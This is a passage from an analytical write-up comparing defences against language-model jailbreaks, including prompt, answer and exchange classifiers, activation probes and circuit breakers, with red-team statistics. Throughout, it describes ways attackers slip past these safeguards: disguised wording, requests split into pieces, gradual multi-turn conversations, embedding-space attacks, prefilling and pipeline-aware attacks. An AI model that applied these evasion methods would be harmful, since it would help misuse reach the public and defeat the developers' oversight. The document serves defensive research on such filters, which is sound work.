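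| The whole conversation | Earlier questions about invoice fraud | Gradual conversations and answers in an agreed code | Conversations with a convincing innocent explanation |
| The model's activations | How the model represents the email | Disguised wording that the model understands | Attacks that make the model represent harmful text as harmless |

### When the conversation helps

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), protected Claude with two fine-tuned language models, one that read only the prompt and one that read only the answer. A language model generated training examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team expected attackers to disguise answers, so it trained the prompt classifier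 to block prompts that tried to set up a code.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that attackers still found gaps. Some got the model to call chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. Others scattered pieces of a request through harmless text and had the model put them together. The prompt classifier missed these requests, but the attack was often recognisable once the model began to answer.

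Anthropic then built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Human red teamers looked for a single method that would get answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier.

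The rate fell by more than half, but the difference could easily be chance, because 226,000 attempts at the older rate would have produced only about four vulnerabilities. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the output classifier it replaced, so the added context may not explain the whole drop. Two later versions, which also read answers in context, had six vulnerabilities in 767,000 attempts, compared with about 14 expected at the older rate. This makes a real improvement more likely, although those versions differed in other ways too.

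Disguising an answer also makes it less likely to be correct. Two attacks that split up the request and obscured the output lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A classifier that forces attackers to use disguises therefore reduces the accuracy of the answers they get, even when it fails to detect those answers. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

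### When the conversation misleads

The attacker writes much of the conversation and may choose wording to influence a classifier that reads it. For this reason, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, withheld the user's request from their output classifiers, to keep the same wording from fooling both the prompt classifier and the output classifier. A service could run an exchange classifier and an answer-only classifier together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions this option but tests the exchange classifier without the answer-only one.

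A long conversation also contains more harmless text that a classifier could wrongly flag. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes and prompted language models detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some of the attacks were synthetic conversations that began innocently and ended with openly malicious requests. For comparison, they also generated conversations that discussed security in a similar way but never became malicious.

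| Detector | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0% | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| The team's selected probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 75.4% |

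Averaging a probe's scores over a whole conversation lets many harmless tokens outweigh a few harmful ones. Taking the highest running average avoids this, but that version flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations. The percentages in the last column are consistent with a set of about 61 conversations, so the smaller differences represent only a few conversations.

Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts, so their figures don't show how well the same detectors would recognise harmful answers. The attacks also became explicit by the end, which should make them easier to detect than conversations in which the attacker never states the goal.

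### Checking the answer as the model writes it

Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a classifier that reads only the finished answer would act too late. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier estimates after every token the probability that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the service stops the answer.

The service can't take back text that the user has already seen, so the highest estimate so far determines the outcome:

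m_T = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_T)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the successive estimates, and T is the current position. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates at five points in an answer are 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is 0.34, which would let the answer through. The maximum reaches 0.9 at the third point, so the service stops the answer there.

This approach should suit a circuit breaker that triggers late. The classifier assesses the harmful opening before the gibberish arrives, so the gibberish can't affect its verdict, as added text did in tests by Eiras and colleagues. This is a prediction, though, because Anthropic tested its streaming classifiers on Claude, not on a model with circuit breakers.

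Repeated checks also give a classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. During training, the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages its scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token is less likely to stop a harmless answer.

A correct detection helps only if the service acts on it quickly. One red teamer in the 2025 test seemed to have found a method that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens, enough for a substantial paragraph, after the classifier had flagged the answer.

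### A probe compared with a circuit breaker

The circuit-breaker paper tested a system that detects harmful representations instead of rerouting them. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the circuit-breaker set and the retain set, the same data they used for rerouting. The probes checked every token of an answer, using activations from a single layer. If they flagged any token as harmful, the system replaced the answer with a refusal.

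One probe was linear, so it scored each token by a weighted sum of the activations, and the other was a small neural network. The team set thresholds so that each system refused about as many ordinary requests as the rerouted model did. The table gives the attack success rate for the embedding-space attack and the average rate over five conditions, including plain requests.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B, embedding attack | Llama-3-8B, average | Mistral-7B, embedding attack | Mistral-7B, average |
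|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.4% | 32.6% | 92.1% | 80.6% |
| With linear probe | 16.8% | 9.0% | 16.3% | 19.0% |
| With small neural probe | 12.2% | 6.8% | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| With rerouting | 9.6% | 3.1% | 15.7% | 11.2% |

Rerouting had the lowest average on both models, but the neural probe did slightly better against the embedding-space attack on Mistral. Assuming the attack produced the same answers with and without a probe, the linear probe stopped 79% of the successful ones on Llama-3 and the neural probe 85%. These figures resemble recall on successes, but they are for a probe on an ordinary model, not a text classifier on a rerouted one.

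The comparison gives the probes an advantage because the attacker didn't know about them or try to avoid them, whereas the attack on the rerouted model optimised its vectors directly against that model. That attack was also the original embedding-space version, which Schwinn and Geisler later improved.

### Why a text classifier is a more independent second check

Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe and rerouting together. The combination might protect less than the separate results imply, because both defences depend on how the model represents harmful text and were trained on the same examples. An attack that makes a harmful answer's vectors resemble harmless ones could get past both defences, but a text classifier doesn't use those vectors.

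The important number is how often the second defence misses harmful answers that got past the first. If a circuit breaker fails against 10% of attacks and a text classifier misses 20% of the resulting answers, 2% of attacks get through both. A probe that misses 60% of those answers would let 6% of attacks through, even if it misses only 10% of harmful answers in general.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* might seem to contradict this, because it presents probes as a valuable addition to text classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers, two text classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than a probe's scores did with a text classifier's. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers.

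The findings are compatible because a probe's independence depends on the defence it is paired with. A probe reads the model's internal activations, which a text classifier doesn't see but a circuit breaker already uses. A service with a circuit breaker would therefore gain most from adding a text classifier first, and could then add a probe to support the classifier.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. This may be true for attacks on a hosted service from outside, but it is not a safe general rule, because embedding-space attacks and conversations that escalate gradually have both defeated a defence that relies on those representations.

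### What the deployed systems achieved

In the 2025 test by Sharma and colleagues, an estimated 183 active red teamers spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one method that would get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. None of them reported a method that got answers to all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which would make it unusable as a product.

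A later version, focused on chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic has since written that its bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a subject. The paper reports none, so the two accounts may refer to different rounds of testing.

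Sharma and colleagues also found that attacks from a sample of red-team prompts succeeded 14% of the time with safety training alone, 2% with a prompt classifier added, and 0.5% when an output classifier was added too. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier, although it read only the answer. Anthropic had trained the classifier for the weapons questions used in these attacks, so a general-purpose filter might do worse.

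*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs, starting with the team's own version of the 2025 system. The table gives computing cost relative to that version.

| Design | What it reads | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Prompt and answer separately | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Answer in context | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
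| Two-stage text classifiers | Answer in context, with a cheap first check | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | Activations first, then activations and text | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the last design, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a text classifier. The system then combines both scores with nearly equal weight. Anthropic says this adds about 1% to the computation for one of its larger models. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,700 hours on this design and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The absence of a known universal jailbreak for the newest design may therefore partly reflect who tested it.

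Google also runs probes in Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues write that their work informed those probes. In their tests, the best results came from using a probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The error bars overlapped, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

Anthropic has continued to use classifiers in its 2026 models. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, Claude Opus 5 uses a probe to screen all traffic for cyber misuse and a language-model classifier to check what the probe flags. The Hacker News (2026) reports that when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the service sends the request to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user. A false alarm then gives the user a weaker answer instead of no answer, so a developer can use a more sensitive classifier.

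According to McKenzie and colleagues, no frontier model is publicly known to use representation rerouting. They suggest that excessive refusals and complicated implementation may have deterred major developers. Pairing a circuit breaker with a text classifier is therefore still mostly a proposal, although the combination of a probe and a text classifier is already in commercial use.

### Who meets the filter

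An embedding-space attack requires the model's weights, and anyone who runs the weights can leave out the filter, whether they downloaded an open model or stole a closed one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 accordingly lists protection against weight theft alongside real-time classifiers.

Users of a hosted service can't switch off its filter, but they can hold a long conversation or send a text prompt that they developed on a public copy of the same model or on a similar model. Prefilling works only if the service lets users write the start of the answer.

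This split is bad for the defender because a filter would probably do best on the outputs of embedding-space attacks, and the people who can run those attacks don't have to use a filter. Multi-turn attackers have to get past one, but the answers they get seem harder to recognise. Tests of filters for hosted circuit-breaker models should therefore focus on multi-turn conversations.

The developer also decides which filter applies to which users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one set of weights released under two names. The public gets Fable 5.1, whose classifiers block some harmless or borderline requests by design. Approved users get Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions, so the same answer could reach one user but not another.

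A service also has to expect attackers who try to evade its filter. McKenzie and colleagues found that attacks designed to defeat a whole pipeline of defences succeeded on 71% of a set of especially harmful requests, while the best ordinary attack succeeded on none. Recall measured on ordinary jailbreaks can therefore greatly overstate how well a filter will do against such attackers.

Ordinary attackers look for answers that the model will give, and whether a filter catches those answers is partly luck, whereas an attacker who plans for the filter keeps only the answers that get past it. Recall measured on ordinary attacks is therefore a fair guide to casual misuse, which may be most of what a service receives. For determined attackers, a high recall figure needs support from a test in which the attackers knew about the filter and tried to beat it. In an earlier post about classifiers that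 save compute by reusing a model's activations, Anthropic likewise advised against taking its own detection results at face value without such a test.
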